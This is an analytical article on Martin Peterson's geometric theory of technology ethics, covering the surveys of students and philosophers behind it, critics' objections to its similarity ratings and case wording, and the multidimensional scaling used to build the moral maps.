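# Martin Peterson's surveys of moral similarity and the maps made from them

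## The theory under test and the people surveyed

The philosopher Martin Peterson held a chair in the history and ethics of professional engineering at Texas A&M University from 2014 to 2026. In a 2017 book, *The Ethics of Technology: A Geometric Analysis of Five Moral Principles*, he proposed treating moral principles as regions on a map. Each point on the map stands for a concrete moral choice about technology, and two points lie close together when the choices are morally alike. To test whether people's moral opinions fit on such a map, he asked students and philosophers to rate how similar pairs of choices are, and computed the points' positions from the ratings.

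Peterson's method addresses a problem in applied ethics. In *Moralens geometri*, a Swedish article on the method, Peterson (2017) asks which acts we have the strongest moral reasons to think right in a concrete situation, when our information is limited and sometimes unreliable. He argues that general theories such as utilitarianism don't settle this, because nobody knows for certain which theory is true. Casuistry, an old method with Catholic roots, does without a theory. It relies on Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike, so someone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another must explain the morally relevant difference. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also avoid grand theory, but they weigh a handful of "mid-level" principles, such as autonomy and justice, against each other. Peterson objects that nobody can say what "weighing" means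 when the things weighed aren't physical objects. His own method keeps the mid-level principles but compares cases instead of weighing the principles.

The geometry comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher at Lund, who holds that a concept is a region in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. The standard example is colour, where light blue is closer to ice blue than ice blue is to mahogany red (Verheyen and Peterson 2020, *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*). A child can learn the word "bird" from a few typical birds, without a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and counts a penguin as a bird because it resembles a crow more than it resembles a typical fish. Gärdenfors did not write about ethics. Whether moral opinion is structured like colour perception is an open empirical question, so Peterson needed surveys.

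### Cases, paradigm cases and regions

A case is a short description of a moral choice about technology, and it occupies one point in the space. Peterson treats the notion of a case as primitive. A paradigm case is one that people take as typical of a single principle, so they know without hesitation which principle to apply. He assumes that no case can be paradigmatic for two principles, though one principle may have several paradigm cases.

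The paradigm cases divide the space into Voronoi regions, one for each principle. A principle's region contains all the points that are closer to its paradigm case than to the paradigm case of any other principle. The borders run halfway between neighbouring paradigm cases, and on a border both principles apply.

An invented case shows the rule at work. Suppose a town wants to hang microphones on its lampposts to detect gunshots, and the microphones will also pick up conversations in the street. Suppose further that the case lies at these distances from five paradigm cases:

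| Paradigm case | Principle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 1.5 |
| The launch of the space shuttle Challenger | Precautionary | 3.1 |
| Choosing among safety improvements in cars | Cost-benefit | 4.0 |
| Subsidies for rural broadband | Fairness | 4.4 |
| Greenhouse-gas emissions | Sustainability | 5.2 |

Censorship is the nearest case on the map, so the town should apply the autonomy principle and ask whether the microphones reduce the residents' freedom. The town can use the map to identify that question but has to answer it itself.

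In *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, a review of the book, Shea (2019) points out that the rule gives no weight to any principle except the one it selects. In the lamppost case, savings in police time would count for nothing, however large. Beauchamp and Childress would let such savings count for something, because their principles hold only prima facie, meaning that one can give way to another. The rule also assigns a principle to every case, even one that resembles none of the paradigm cases. Verheyen and Peterson accept that very dissimilar new cases might be a reason to revise the list of principles, but the geometry doesn't determine how dissimilar they must be.

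Shea explains that Peterson has two ways of locating a paradigm case. One can pick it in advance (*ex ante*), given some direct reason to think it is the most typical case for the principle. Or one can gather ordinary cases to which the principle clearly applies and take their centre of gravity (*ex post*). A "paradigm case" found by the second method may be only a point on the map that matches no described case. In another review, *Martin Peterson*, Lokhorst (2018) finds the book confused here, because one passage starts from nonparadigmatic cases and the four-step recipe that follows starts from paradigm cases. He would change the first passage to match the second. But the two passages more likely describe the two methods, since the first contains the words "ex-post", and his change would remove the distinction between them.

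When a principle has several paradigm cases, the same case can fall under different principles depending on which paradigm case one measures from, so the regions overlap. Peterson calls the overlap a moral grey zone, where an act can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

### The five principles

Peterson defends five principles for technology. All of them have the same form, and the list below follows the definitions that Verheyen and Peterson gave their respondents. A technological intervention is morally right only if:

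- **Cost-benefit principle:** its benefits minus its costs, counting everyone it affects, exceed those of every alternative.
- **Precautionary principle:** people take reasonable precautions against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- **Sustainability principle:** it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- **Autonomy principle:** the people it affects lose none of their independence, self-governance or freedom.
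- **Fairness principle:** it creates no unfair inequalities among the people it affects.

Each principle uses "only if", so it gives a condition that a right intervention has to meet, but meeting it may not be enough. With this wording, the cost-benefit principle also implies that when two options tie for best, neither can be right, because neither exceeds every alternative. Elsewhere Peterson writes "at least as large as", which removes the problem.

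In *The Ethics of Technology*, her 2017 review of the book, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects that the definitions rely on words like "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair". A ban on unfair inequalities is little help to someone who doesn't already know which inequalities are unfair. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants verdicts from the principles, but less serious for the surveys, in which respondents only had to choose the principle that should apply. Still, two people who both choose fairness for a case may have quite different inequalities in mind, and their answers would look the same in the data.

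Peterson claims that the five principles are necessary, and together sufficient, for analysing ethical issues about technology. Lokhorst replies that Peterson offers no proof, and that four or six principles would divide the space just as well. One possible addition is the maximin principle, which favours the option with the best worst outcome. Peterson does allow for revision if cases turn up that the five can't plausibly handle, but this is in tension with his claim that they are sufficient. The surveys can't do much to settle the matter, because people choosing from a list of five can show whether they find a use for each principle, but not whether they would have preferred a sixth.

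### A claim about people and a claim about ethics

The theory makes two claims, and the surveys directly test only the descriptive one, that people's similarity ratings form a shared moral space in which the principles occupy separate regions. This claim could turn out false, either because respondents disagree too much for their pooled ratings to put the cases in stable positions, or because the cases for which they choose the same principle don't lie near each other.

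The normative claim is that we ought to apply the principle of the nearest paradigm case. The survey results can't settle whether this is true, because people might be poor judges of moral similarity, and respondents can agree and still be wrong. Peterson says he isn't trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", and he counts similarity ratings as value judgements themselves. Verheyen and Peterson likewise say they aim to study the moral opinions people actually hold.

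The book's position is less clear. Shrader-Frechette quotes passages in which the method "determines" right and wrong in each case, and others in which Peterson declines to say whether the majority's opinion is a good guide to the correct one. The publisher's blurb also mixes the claims, describing philosophers and engineering students as applying the principles roughly, but not exactly, as advocates of the method think they ought to. Any argument from the ratings to a norm needs a further premise about how accurate the ratings are.

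In 2019 Peterson extended the method to autonomous systems. He proposed that engineers represent a machine's moral principles as regions in such a space, without having to specify a utility function in advance. The surveys matter to this proposal because aligning a machine with human values this way requires distances between cases, and if people's ratings form no common space, it is unclear whose distances the engineers should use.

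### The respondents

The first student survey is the best documented of the studies behind the book. Peterson had 583 of his own students at Texas A&M compare ten cases in pairs. Between 30 and 52 students rated each pair, except for two of the 45 possible pairs, which have no data. That makes between 1,290 and 2,236 ratings in total, or about two to four per student, so the map combines ratings from many students who each rated only a small part of it. Peterson published the result in early 2017. The university's review board had approved the book's experiment under a 2015 number, which suggests that the students answered in 2015 or 2016. The sample likely came from Peterson's engineering ethics course, which enrolled roughly 700 to 900 students a term in those years, though he says nothing about recruitment in the Swedish article beyond "my students".

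The second study surveyed 240 philosophers. Peterson gives that figure near the end of the article but doesn't say when or how he recruited them. Shrader-Frechette describes them as professional philosophers, and many were evidently American. According to Shea, only 41% of the respondents chose the sustainability principle for a climate case that Peterson regarded as a paradigm, and he explained the low figure by arguing that many of them were American and that Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea doubts that professional philosophers would judge the case that way, and the explanation does seem a strained defence of the case's status as a paradigm.

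Peterson mentions the third study in the same sentence as the philosophers' survey, but does not say how many people took part or who they were. The publisher says Peterson's book covers three large studies, more than 1,000 subjects and fifteen real-world cases, and names only philosophers and engineering students as participants. If these are the same three studies and nobody took part twice, the third had at least 178 respondents, drawn from one or both of those groups.

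For their separate and more demanding 2020 study, Verheyen and Peterson recruited students from a mandatory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M's College Station campus, who took part for partial course credit. The ethics approval number dates from 2019. Every student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases, and the whole survey took a median of 26 minutes. Students chose principles before rating similarity in Survey A and after rating it in Survey B.

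The headline figure of 475 counts everyone who finished. Verheyen and Peterson then dropped students who failed an attention check, reported not understanding the instructions, or admitted to too little effort:

| Version | Finished | Dropped | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 219 | 46 (21%) | 173 |
| Survey B | 256 | 37 (14%) | 219 |
| Both | 475 | 83 (17%) | 392 |

Another 204 students from the same course, who had taken neither version, rated a reduced set of five cases, one for each principle.

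At the review board's request, Verheyen and Peterson collected no demographic data from individuals. According to university statistics, the students they invited were 78% male and mostly under 26, and 47% were White, 21% Hispanic, 15% international and 12% Asian. By Peterson's count, the course had about 1,200 students in spring 2019 and 1,050 that autumn, so if the respondents all came from one of those terms, fewer than half of the class finished the survey.

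These students also had some familiarity with engineering ethics. Lokhorst calls the five principles a list of topics currently fashionable in the field and well known to its students. Verheyen and Peterson describe the Survey B group as having had no previous exposure to the principles, because these students rated similarity before they chose principles. But they were taking a course in engineering ethics at the university where Peterson held his chair, and the order of the survey tasks doesn't rule out that they had already learned the principles in class.

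## The case descriptions and the two survey questions

Respondents in both student surveys read short descriptions of cases, chose the principle that should apply, and rated how similar pairs of cases were.

For the first task in the 2020 study, Verheyen and Peterson asked students, "Which moral principle should in your opinion be applied to this case?" Students chose from the five principles, each with its definition, and a sixth option, "none of the principles listed here". The percentages for each case add up to about 100, so each student evidently picked one answer per case. A student who thought that fairness and autonomy both mattered had to leave one out. Students also didn't say whether the act in the case was right, so two who chose the cost-benefit principle may have disagreed about that.

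In the second task, students answered the question "How similar are the following cases from a moral point of view?" on a 7-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". Verheyen and Peterson told them not to consider accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, with "NOT" in capitals, but didn't say which characteristics to use instead. They randomised the order of the cases, the answer options and the pairs.

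The similarity question in the first student survey was nearly the same, but a lower number meant that the cases were more alike. Peterson describes the scale as one to seven, but in the caption of his table, 0 means fully alike and 7 means no moral similarity. The caption is probably right, because one pair has an average of 0.9, which would be impossible if the lowest rating were 1.

Students in the first survey rated only a few pairs each, but in 2020 every student rated all 45 pairs, and each case came up in nine of them. Each description was about 100–200 words long, so reading both descriptions afresh for every pair would have meant reading 9,000 to 18,000 words. The median student finished the whole survey in 26 minutes. Most students must have rated many of the pairs from memory or after a glance, which probably gives extra influence to the details that stand out most.

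Verheyen and Peterson guarded against careless answers. In three control items, they told students to click a particular number. At the end, they asked students whether their effort was good enough for a scientific report, and promised them the course credit whatever they answered. These checks would catch someone who clicked without reading, but not someone who read each case quickly and only once.

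### The ten cases and the principles students chose

Verheyen and Peterson wanted two paradigm cases for each principle. They took some from Peterson's book and wrote a couple of new ones. Each description ends with a question about whether some act is, was or would be morally right.

In the Challenger case, students read that the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his superiors that cold weather could make a seal leak, first about six months before the 1986 launch and again the night before. He had no data to prove it. The shuttle exploded and killed seven astronauts. The moral question in the case is whether it was right to ignore his unproven warning.

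In the CO2 case, US agencies put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $21, but only a figure between $36 and $88 would justify the cost of a significant reduction. Students had to consider whether it would be right to spend tax money on cuts that cost much more than the damage they prevent.

In the SpaceX case, local bodies in Texas offered the company about $20 million in incentives to build a launchpad near the village of Boca Chica. The villagers face evacuations and possible damage to their property, while the larger city of Brownsville gets the returns. The question is whether SpaceX may leave the villagers uncompensated.

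The table gives the share of students who chose the intended principle for each case, and the most popular alternative.

| Case | Intended principle | Survey A | Survey B | Most popular alternative (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing design improvements in cars | Cost-benefit | 58% | 68% | Precautionary (27%, 22%) |
| The cost of CO2 emissions | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% | Sustainability (33%, 27%) |
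| The Challenger disaster | Precautionary | 86% | 82% | None of the five (6%, 11%) |
| Is trichloroethylene a human carcinogen? | Precautionary | 86% | 79% | Sustainability (6%, 7%) |
| The Ten Mile Creek Basin | Sustainability | 75% | 76% | Cost-benefit (13%, 10%) |
| Biodiesel in the transport sector | Sustainability | 73% | 76% | Cost-benefit (15%, 14%) |
| Internet censorship and surveillance in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% | Fairness (10%, 11%) |
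| Fracking and self-governance in Denton | Autonomy | 69% | 78% | Sustainability (12%) in A, fairness (10%) in B |
| Broadband access in North Dakota | Fairness | 65% | 66% | Cost-benefit (19%, 14%) |
| The SpaceX launchpad in Boca Chica | Fairness | 62% | 59% | Autonomy (17%, 23%) |

In both versions, the intended principle was the most common choice for every case. On average, about 70% of students chose it in Survey A and 72% in Survey B, compared with the 17% or so expected from random choice among six options. Only 9% of students chose the intended principle for all ten cases, and agreement was noticeably lower on the cost-benefit and fairness cases than on the rest. A third of the students in Survey A saw the CO2 case as a question of sustainability.

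The Challenger result repeats that of the first student survey, in which 89.5% chose the precautionary principle. Peterson considers that as close to unanimity as one can get in practice from students, who aren't always motivated to read the questions before answering. The case also drew the most "none" answers in 2020, possibly because some students saw it as a matter of managers' professional duties. Across all ten cases, students chose "none" only 3% of the time in Survey A and 4% in Survey B.

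These percentages support the study's design more than they support the theory. Verheyen and Peterson picked or wrote each case to represent one principle, so high agreement mainly means that students recognised the intended principle. A fairer sample would include cases that were not chosen to fit a principle.

### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette thinks the similarity question is incoherent. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, she argues that people can't rate moral similarity until someone tells them the respect in which to compare the cases, such as fairness, consent to risk, beneficial consequences or catastrophic ones. If one respondent compares two cases for their catastrophic consequences and another for fairness, they are using the same label for different concepts, and there is little justification for adding up their answers. Lokhorst makes the same point with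 a list of 120 virtues, from acceptance to zeal, any of which might be the relevant respect.

An invented example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that half the respondents compare cases by how dangerous they are, and the other half by who has to bear the burdens. The numbers are dissimilarities, so a larger number means less alike:

| Pair | Respondents who compare danger | Respondents who compare burdens | Average |
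|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and SpaceX | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| SpaceX and rural broadband | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Challenger and rural broadband | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The SpaceX case is equally far from the other two when the answers are averaged, but none of these respondents thinks it is, so a map drawn from the averages would not represent any respondent's opinion.

Peterson anticipated the objection in his book. Shrader-Frechette quotes him asking why we should think people can make accurate comparisons along predefined dimensions. On his view, respondents rate overall similarity, and the researcher then proposes an interpretation of the dimensions that emerge. She replies that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, we have no reason to trust their judgments of similarity in an unnamed one.

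Her retort is too quick. People can often see that two strangers are sisters without being able to say which features show it, so overall likeness may well be easier to judge than one component. But birth records can confirm that two people are sisters, and there is no comparable check for moral similarity, so it is hard to know whether respondents are good at judging it.

Peterson replied to both critics in 2018 and argued that their objections to MDS showed they were unfamiliar with a widely used technique. Researchers use MDS when they don't know in advance which dimensions matter to people, and identify the dimensions afterwards. Verheyen and Peterson later explained that participants aren't told which characteristics to compare and don't have to put their considerations into words. The researcher infers what they relied on by relating the geometry of the map to what is known about the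 items. Colours are the model for this, because ratings of how similar shades look can be represented in a space whose dimensions are hue, chroma and lightness.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, because a question can leave open the respect in which cases are similar and still produce informative ratings. It is a poor answer to the worry about averaging, though. The method works for colours because most people see them along the same dimensions, and the critics doubt that people judge moral cases along the same dimensions. MDS also produces a map from any table, including the invented one above. It takes data to show whether respondents share enough of a standard for their average to be meaningful. Peterson's 2018 reply contained no new data, and Verheyen and Peterson designed the 2020 study to supply some.

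In that study, students who took Survey A had just sorted the cases under five principles, so they already had a basis for comparing them. Students who took Survey B rated similarity first and had to find their own basis. Agreement among the Survey B students is therefore better evidence against Shrader-Frechette and Lokhorst's objection, provided that these students hadn't already learned the principles elsewhere.

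### Whether thin descriptions steer the answer

Shrader-Frechette also objects that the case descriptions leave out most of the morally relevant facts. One case in Peterson's book is about whether it is wrong not to reduce greenhouse-gas emissions. By her account, its factual content is a brief quotation from a 2014 report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, about the rise in emissions since pre-industrial times. Respondents learned nothing from it about the costs and benefits of acting, the poor countries that have emitted least and stand to suffer most, or the threat to those countries' self-determination.

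She makes the same complaint about a case on Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. Respondents read about the triple meltdown at Fukushima, the 22% of German electricity that came from reactors, and the plan to close them by 2022. The description left out subsidies, legal limits on the industry's liability for accidents, and public opposition. Most respondents chose sustainability for the first case and the precautionary principle for the second. She suspects that fuller descriptions would have led many of them to choose cost-benefit, fairness or autonomy.

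The 2020 study offers some support for her suspicion, because its CO2 case is also about cutting emissions but presents the issue in dollars per ton. There, the cost-benefit principle came first and sustainability second. Peterson could fairly reply that these are different cases, one about whether to cut emissions at all and the other about whether to pay more for the cuts than they are worth. But then the principle depends on how someone describes the choice, and a person worried about climate policy has to settle on a description before the map is useful.

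Verheyen and Peterson nearly concede the point. They think the Challenger case would probably have landed in a grey area between the precautionary and cost-benefit principles if its description had included figures for the cost of postponing the launch. They don't treat this as a flaw, and for a paradigm case it arguably isn't one, since such a case is supposed to be typical of a single principle. But the complicating facts are rarely missing from real decisions, and a manager at the launch would have known what a delay cost.

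Only 41% of the philosophers applied the sustainability principle to the climate case. This complicates the charge, because a description that mentions only emissions evidently didn't push most of them towards sustainability. Peterson's appeal to American scepticism about climate change, which Shea doubts, also fits the question badly. Someone who doubts that emissions do much harm can still think that sustainability is the right principle to apply and conclude that it permits the emissions.

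A more likely explanation is that the philosophers already knew the arguments about cost, precaution and fairness, and filled in what the description left out. If so, thin descriptions mostly influence people who know little else about the subject, and Shrader-Frechette is roughly right about what would happen if everyone had more facts. This would be a problem especially for the student surveys, because few undergraduates know much about a reservoir in Florida or the history of an industrial solvent.

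### The wording of the 2020 cases

Readers can check the published case texts to see how much the wording gives away the answer. Verheyen and Peterson call these texts summaries, but they are about as long as the descriptions the students read, so the wording is likely the same or very close.

The worst example is the case about Denton, a city in Texas. In 2014 Denton passed an ordinance that effectively banned fracking, and the following year the state legislature took away cities' power to regulate it. Under the autonomy principle, an intervention must not reduce people's "independence, self-governance or freedom". The description uses these three nouns twice, in the same order, and "self-governance" is also in the title. The first time, they describe what the property owners felt they had lost. The closing question presents this loss as a fact, and students have to say whether it was right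 to restrict the owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom". The description leaves out the people who wanted to drill, whose own freedom the city's ban had restricted.

A student could choose the intended principle for the Denton case by matching words, but copied vocabulary can't explain much of the overall pattern. If it were the main factor, the Denton case should have had the highest agreement of the ten, and it didn't. In Survey A, 69% chose autonomy for Denton and 83% chose it for Chinese censorship, where the only word taken from the definition's list is "freedom". The two precautionary cases contain none of the words "precautionary", "safeguard", "uncertain" and "threats", yet between 79% and 86% of students chose the intended principle. Both cost-benefit cases use the word "cost" repeatedly, but they had two of the lowest shares in Survey A.

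The choice of facts might explain more of it. Both precautionary descriptions describe a suspicion that nobody could yet prove, and neither gives a figure for what caution would have cost. The description of the Ten Mile Creek reservoir, taken almost word for word from the construction company Skanska, refers to the project's "obvious environmental benefits" and mentions no drawbacks. The broader form of Shrader-Frechette's charge concerns this selection of facts, and the 2020 texts largely support it.

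Verheyen and Peterson tried to keep superficial likeness out of the similarity ratings. They chose two cases for each principle that had no obvious content in common, so internet censorship in China shares a principle with fracking in Texas. The set also contains cases with the same subject but different principles, and students clearly responded to more than the subject. Challenger and SpaceX are both about dangerous rockets, but only 5–6% of students applied the precautionary principle to the SpaceX case, and only 1–2% applied fairness to Challenger.

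In the ten published texts, "freedom" occurs only in the two autonomy cases, "suspicion" only in the two precautionary cases, and "cost" only in the two cost-benefit cases. Students told to ignore factual, physical and historical similarities could still pair cases by these words. However, two cases about freedom can be expected to contain the word, so the shared vocabulary may reflect a real moral similarity. One way to find out would be to give some students a Denton case without the three nouns and compare the answers, but the 2020 study used only one version of each case.

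In Survey B, students rated similarity before they saw any definitions, so the Denton wording couldn't have reminded them of a definition they had just read. The order of tasks doesn't remove this problem for the principle choices, because students in both versions had the definitions in front of them when they chose.

The order also doesn't establish that the students were new to the principles. Verheyen and Peterson don't report what the course had covered before the survey. According to his CV, Peterson taught engineering ethics at Texas A&M every autumn and spring from 2014 to 2020, and his textbook *Ethics for Engineers* came out in 2019, the year the study received ethics approval. This doesn't prove that his five principles were on the syllabus. The course had eight instructors in each of the two main terms of 2019, and they may not all have taught the same material. But it would be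 surprising if none of the students had come across the principles in class. If many had, the close match between the principle choices in Surveys A and B is much less informative, because both groups could have been applying what they had learned before the survey.

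## How the ratings became maps and what the maps showed

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods for turning a table of dissimilarities into points in a space. As Abdi (2022) explains in *Multidimensional Scaling*, the points get coordinates that make the distances between them approximate the distances in the table as closely as possible. Someone who knew only the distances between ten cities could use MDS to redraw the map, although the result might come out rotated or mirrored. For the moral maps the procedure has four steps:

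1. Average the ratings of each pair of cases. Ten cases make 45 pairs, so this gives up to 45 numbers.
2. Express the averages as dissimilarities, so that a larger number means less alike. The ratings in the first student survey already had this form. In the 2020 study a larger number meant more alike, so Verheyen and Peterson subtracted each average from 8. An average similarity of 5.5 became a dissimilarity of 2.5.
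3. Choose a number of dimensions and place the ten points so that their distances match the dissimilarities as well as possible.
4. Measure how much misfit remains.

### Four cases from the first survey

Peterson printed the full table of averages from the first student survey in his Swedish article. These are the figures for four of the ten cases:

| | Case 5 | Case 7 | Case 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
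| Case 7 | 0.9 | | |
| Case 8 | 2.5 | 4.4 | |
| Case 10 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Put case 5 at (0, 0) and case 7 at (0.9, 0). Case 10 then needs a position (x, y) that is 1.9 from the first point and 2.2 from the second:

x² + y² = 1.9² and (x − 0.9)² + y² = 2.2²

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.81 − 1.8x = 1.23, so x is about −0.23 and y is about 1.89. Using y = −1.89 instead gives a mirror-image map with the same distances. The three cases fit on a flat map with no error.

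Case 8 can't be placed where its distances match all the students' ratings. It should be 2.5 from case 5, which is 0.9 from case 7, so it can be at most 3.4 from case 7. But the students' average for cases 7 and 8 is 4.4. The three figures break the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Adding dimensions or measuring distance differently can't solve this, because every ordinary distance measure obeys the rule.

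Of the 104 triples of cases in the table with complete data, only cases 5, 7 and 8 break the triangle inequality. This is fairly weak evidence that moral similarity behaves like distance, because 37 of the 43 averages lie between 2.4 and 4.8, and any three numbers in that range satisfy the inequality.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this triple's failure. The standard deviation for each pair was just over 1, and at least 30 students rated each pair, so the standard error of an average is only about 0.2. Perhaps case 5 resembles case 7 in one respect and case 8 in another, which is the kind of problem that Shrader-Frechette and Lokhorst predicted. But the table may also contain a misprint. Cases 5 and 7 differ by at most 0.4 in their distances to each of the six other cases for which both figures exist, but by 1.9 in their distances to case 8. The odd figure of 2.5 is also right next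 to another 2.5 in the table, so a copying error seems quite possible, though only the original ratings could settle the question.

### Stress, and two kinds of MDS

When the numbers don't fit, MDS has to compromise. For cases 5, 7 and 8, one compromise is to put all three on a straight line and spread the error evenly:

| Pair | Dissimilarity | Distance on the map | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
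| 5 and 7 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 8 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 0.11 |
| 7 and 8 | 4.40 | 4.07 | 0.11 |

The usual summary of the misfit is a number called stress-1:

stress-1 = √[ Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cases i and j on the map, d̂ᵢⱼ is their dissimilarity after any permitted rescaling, and the sums run over all pairs. A perfect map has a stress of 0. In the example, without rescaling, the squared errors add up to 0.33 and the squared distances to 26.1, so the stress is about 0.11.

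The first student map and the 2020 maps were made with different versions of MDS. Peterson made the first student map with classical MDS, which treats the ratings as actual distances. It squares them, centres the resulting table so that every row and column averages zero, and calculates the coordinates by matrix algebra. The first axis accounts for as much of the spread between the points as any single axis can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A two-dimensional map keeps only the first two axes. Classical MDS doesn't minimise stress, though one can still calculate the stress of the map it produces.

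Verheyen and Peterson used interval MDS, which moves the points to reduce the stress and may also rescale the dissimilarities by the formula d̂ = a + bδ, where δ is the original dissimilarity and a and b are the same for every pair. Adding 1 to each of the three awkward figures gives 1.9, 3.5 and 5.4. The first two now add up exactly to the third, so the stress falls to zero. Adding a constant can also greatly reduce the stress with real data. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022) analyse the correlations between eight intelligence-test items in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, a paper on the software that Verheyen and Peterson used. The stress is .227 when the program may only multiply the dissimilarities by a constant, and .080 when it may also add a constant.

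The extra freedom is reasonable for ratings, because the zero point of a rating scale is often arbitrary. If every student in 2020 had rated two cases "very similar", the dissimilarity between the cases would have been 8 − 7 = 1, although they naturally belong at the same point. Interval MDS can subtract the extra 1. A dissimilarity of 4 then no longer means "twice as far" as one of 2, but Peterson's theory does not need such ratios, since the rule of the nearest paradigm case depends only on which distance is shortest.

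The zero point matters more for classical MDS, because "fully alike" has to mean a distance of zero. The first survey's scale probably met this condition, since Shrader-Frechette reports a range of 0 to 7 in the book, and the caption of Peterson's table gives the same range.

### The first student map

Peterson's first map has two dimensions. In the table of dissimilarities used to make it, cases 4 and 8 are the outliers, with averages of about 4.1 and 3.8 against the other cases. Cases 5 and 10 are the most central, with averages of about 2.9 each.

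The table has no figures comparing case 3 with case 5 or case 6 with case 9. Classical MDS needs a complete table, so Peterson must have filled the two gaps, but he doesn't explain how. Software for interval MDS can ignore missing pairs by giving them a weight of zero. He doesn't report a stress value for the map. He says that a fully correct representation of the 45 comparisons could take as many as 44 dimensions. This is a mistake, because ten points never need more than nine dimensions, and the figures printed for cases 5, 7 and 8 can't be represented exactly in any number of dimensions.

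To draw the regions, Peterson first located the paradigm case for each principle *ex post*, as the centre of gravity of the cases to which most students applied that principle. Nearly every case fell in the region of the principle that most students applied to it. The only exceptions were two precautionary cases, one of which fell in the sustainability region and the other in the fairness region. Peterson concludes that the students' opinions are coherent, in the sense that the students apply the same principle to cases they find similar.

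Eight of the ten cases matched, but the method guaranteed two of those matches. According to the labels on the map, students assigned four cases to the precautionary principle, two each to cost-benefit and autonomy, and one each to sustainability and fairness. The centre of gravity of a single case is the case itself, so the sustainability and fairness cases had to land in their own regions. Of the other eight cases, which could have landed elsewhere, six matched. The two that didn't were both among the four assigned to the precautionary principle.

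The method also makes matches more likely for principles with more than one case, since each case pulls the centre towards itself. Suppose that four cases lie on a line at positions 0, 4, 6 and 12, and that most people apply fairness to the first two and autonomy to the last two. The centres are at 2 and 9, and all four cases match. If someone had instead chosen the cases at 0 and 6 as the paradigm cases in advance, the case at 4 would fall under autonomy because it is closer to 6 than to 0. The match would then fail, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Leaving each case out when computing the centre it has to match would reduce the problem, but a principle with only one case would then have no centre.

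The alternative is to choose the paradigm cases *ex ante*. Peterson suggests that near-unanimity about the Challenger case is a reason to treat it this way. The same survey produced both this near-unanimity and the map, but the near-unanimity was in the principle choices and the map is based on the similarity ratings, so the two could still conflict. Peterson's second version of the map uses six of the ten cases as paradigm cases, two of them for the precautionary principle. This leaves only four ordinary cases to test the regions. One of these, a cost-benefit case, falls under either cost-benefit or precaution, depending on which precautionary paradigm case is used to measure the distance. Peterson presents it as an example of a moral grey zone. He doesn't report the results for the other three.

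Neither version is much of a test, because the map is partly fitted to the answers it is supposed to predict if the centres are computed afterwards, and there are hardly any cases left to predict if the paradigm cases are fixed beforehand. Peterson also reports that the philosophers he surveyed gave nearly the same similarity ratings as the students, so that the principles' regions had about the same sizes and relative positions. He takes this as a sign that the results aren't arbitrary, but gives no figures for how close the resemblance was.

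### What the dimensions mean

In his book, Peterson interprets the dimensions of the moral space as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea, in *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, thinks this may be plausible but wants more argument for it, because the dimensions are so important for understanding how the principles relate to each other.

His doubt is well founded, because the researcher chooses the labels and the respondents never see the dimensions. The directions of the axes are also a matter of choice, because rotating a map leaves every distance unchanged. The ratings fit a map with a "freedom" axis no better than the same map turned by thirty degrees. And with only ten cases on the map, it's usually not hard to find a theme that increases roughly from left to right.

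A standard way to check such a reading would be to ask new respondents how much freedom is at stake in each case, how uncertain its outcome is and how far into the future its effects reach, and then see whether each set of ratings rises steadily in some direction across the map. If the freedom ratings didn't, that label would have to be dropped. Verheyen and Peterson don't name the dimensions of their 2020 maps.

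A case's region depends only on its distances to the paradigm cases, so the same principle would apply to it whatever the axes were called. But without a convincing interpretation of the axes, the map can't show why two cases are alike, and someone who disagrees with a case's position can dispute little except the ratings.

### The 2020 maps

Verheyen and Peterson computed maps in two and three dimensions from each version of their survey, and compared the stress with that of 10,000 tables of random numbers:

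| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Survey A | .155 | .088 |
| Survey B | .167 | .088 |
| Random tables, average | .235 | .140 |
| Random tables, standard deviation | .020 | .016 |
| Threshold | .174 | .092 |

The threshold is the random average minus three standard deviations. All four maps have a lower stress than this, though not by much.

The statistician Joseph Kruskal suggested in 1964, as a rule of thumb, that a stress of .20 is poor, .10 is fair and .05 is good. By that standard, the two-dimensional maps are between poor and fair, and the three-dimensional ones are slightly better than fair. Mair and colleagues warn against applying these labels mechanically, partly because stress tends to rise with the number of points. But the moral maps have only ten points, too few for this to explain their stress. Mair and colleagues are also sceptical of the comparison with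 random tables. Stress varies little from one random table to the next, and real data almost always have some structure, so most maps pass the test. Verheyen and Peterson did, however, use a stricter threshold than the usual one, which is the average minus two standard deviations.

They also ran permutation tests, which Mair and colleagues consider sharper. Such a test shuffles the 45 actual dissimilarities among the pairs, so that the figure for Challenger and SpaceX might be assigned to biodiesel and Chinese censorship, and computes a new map. It does this many times. If it made no difference which figure belonged to which pair, the real map would fit about as well as the shuffled ones. Each of the four real maps fitted much better, with p-values between .0003 and .0009. This is convincing evidence that the averages have some structure, but it doesn't show which structure. A table in which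 the cases formed two clusters, or seven, could also pass the test.

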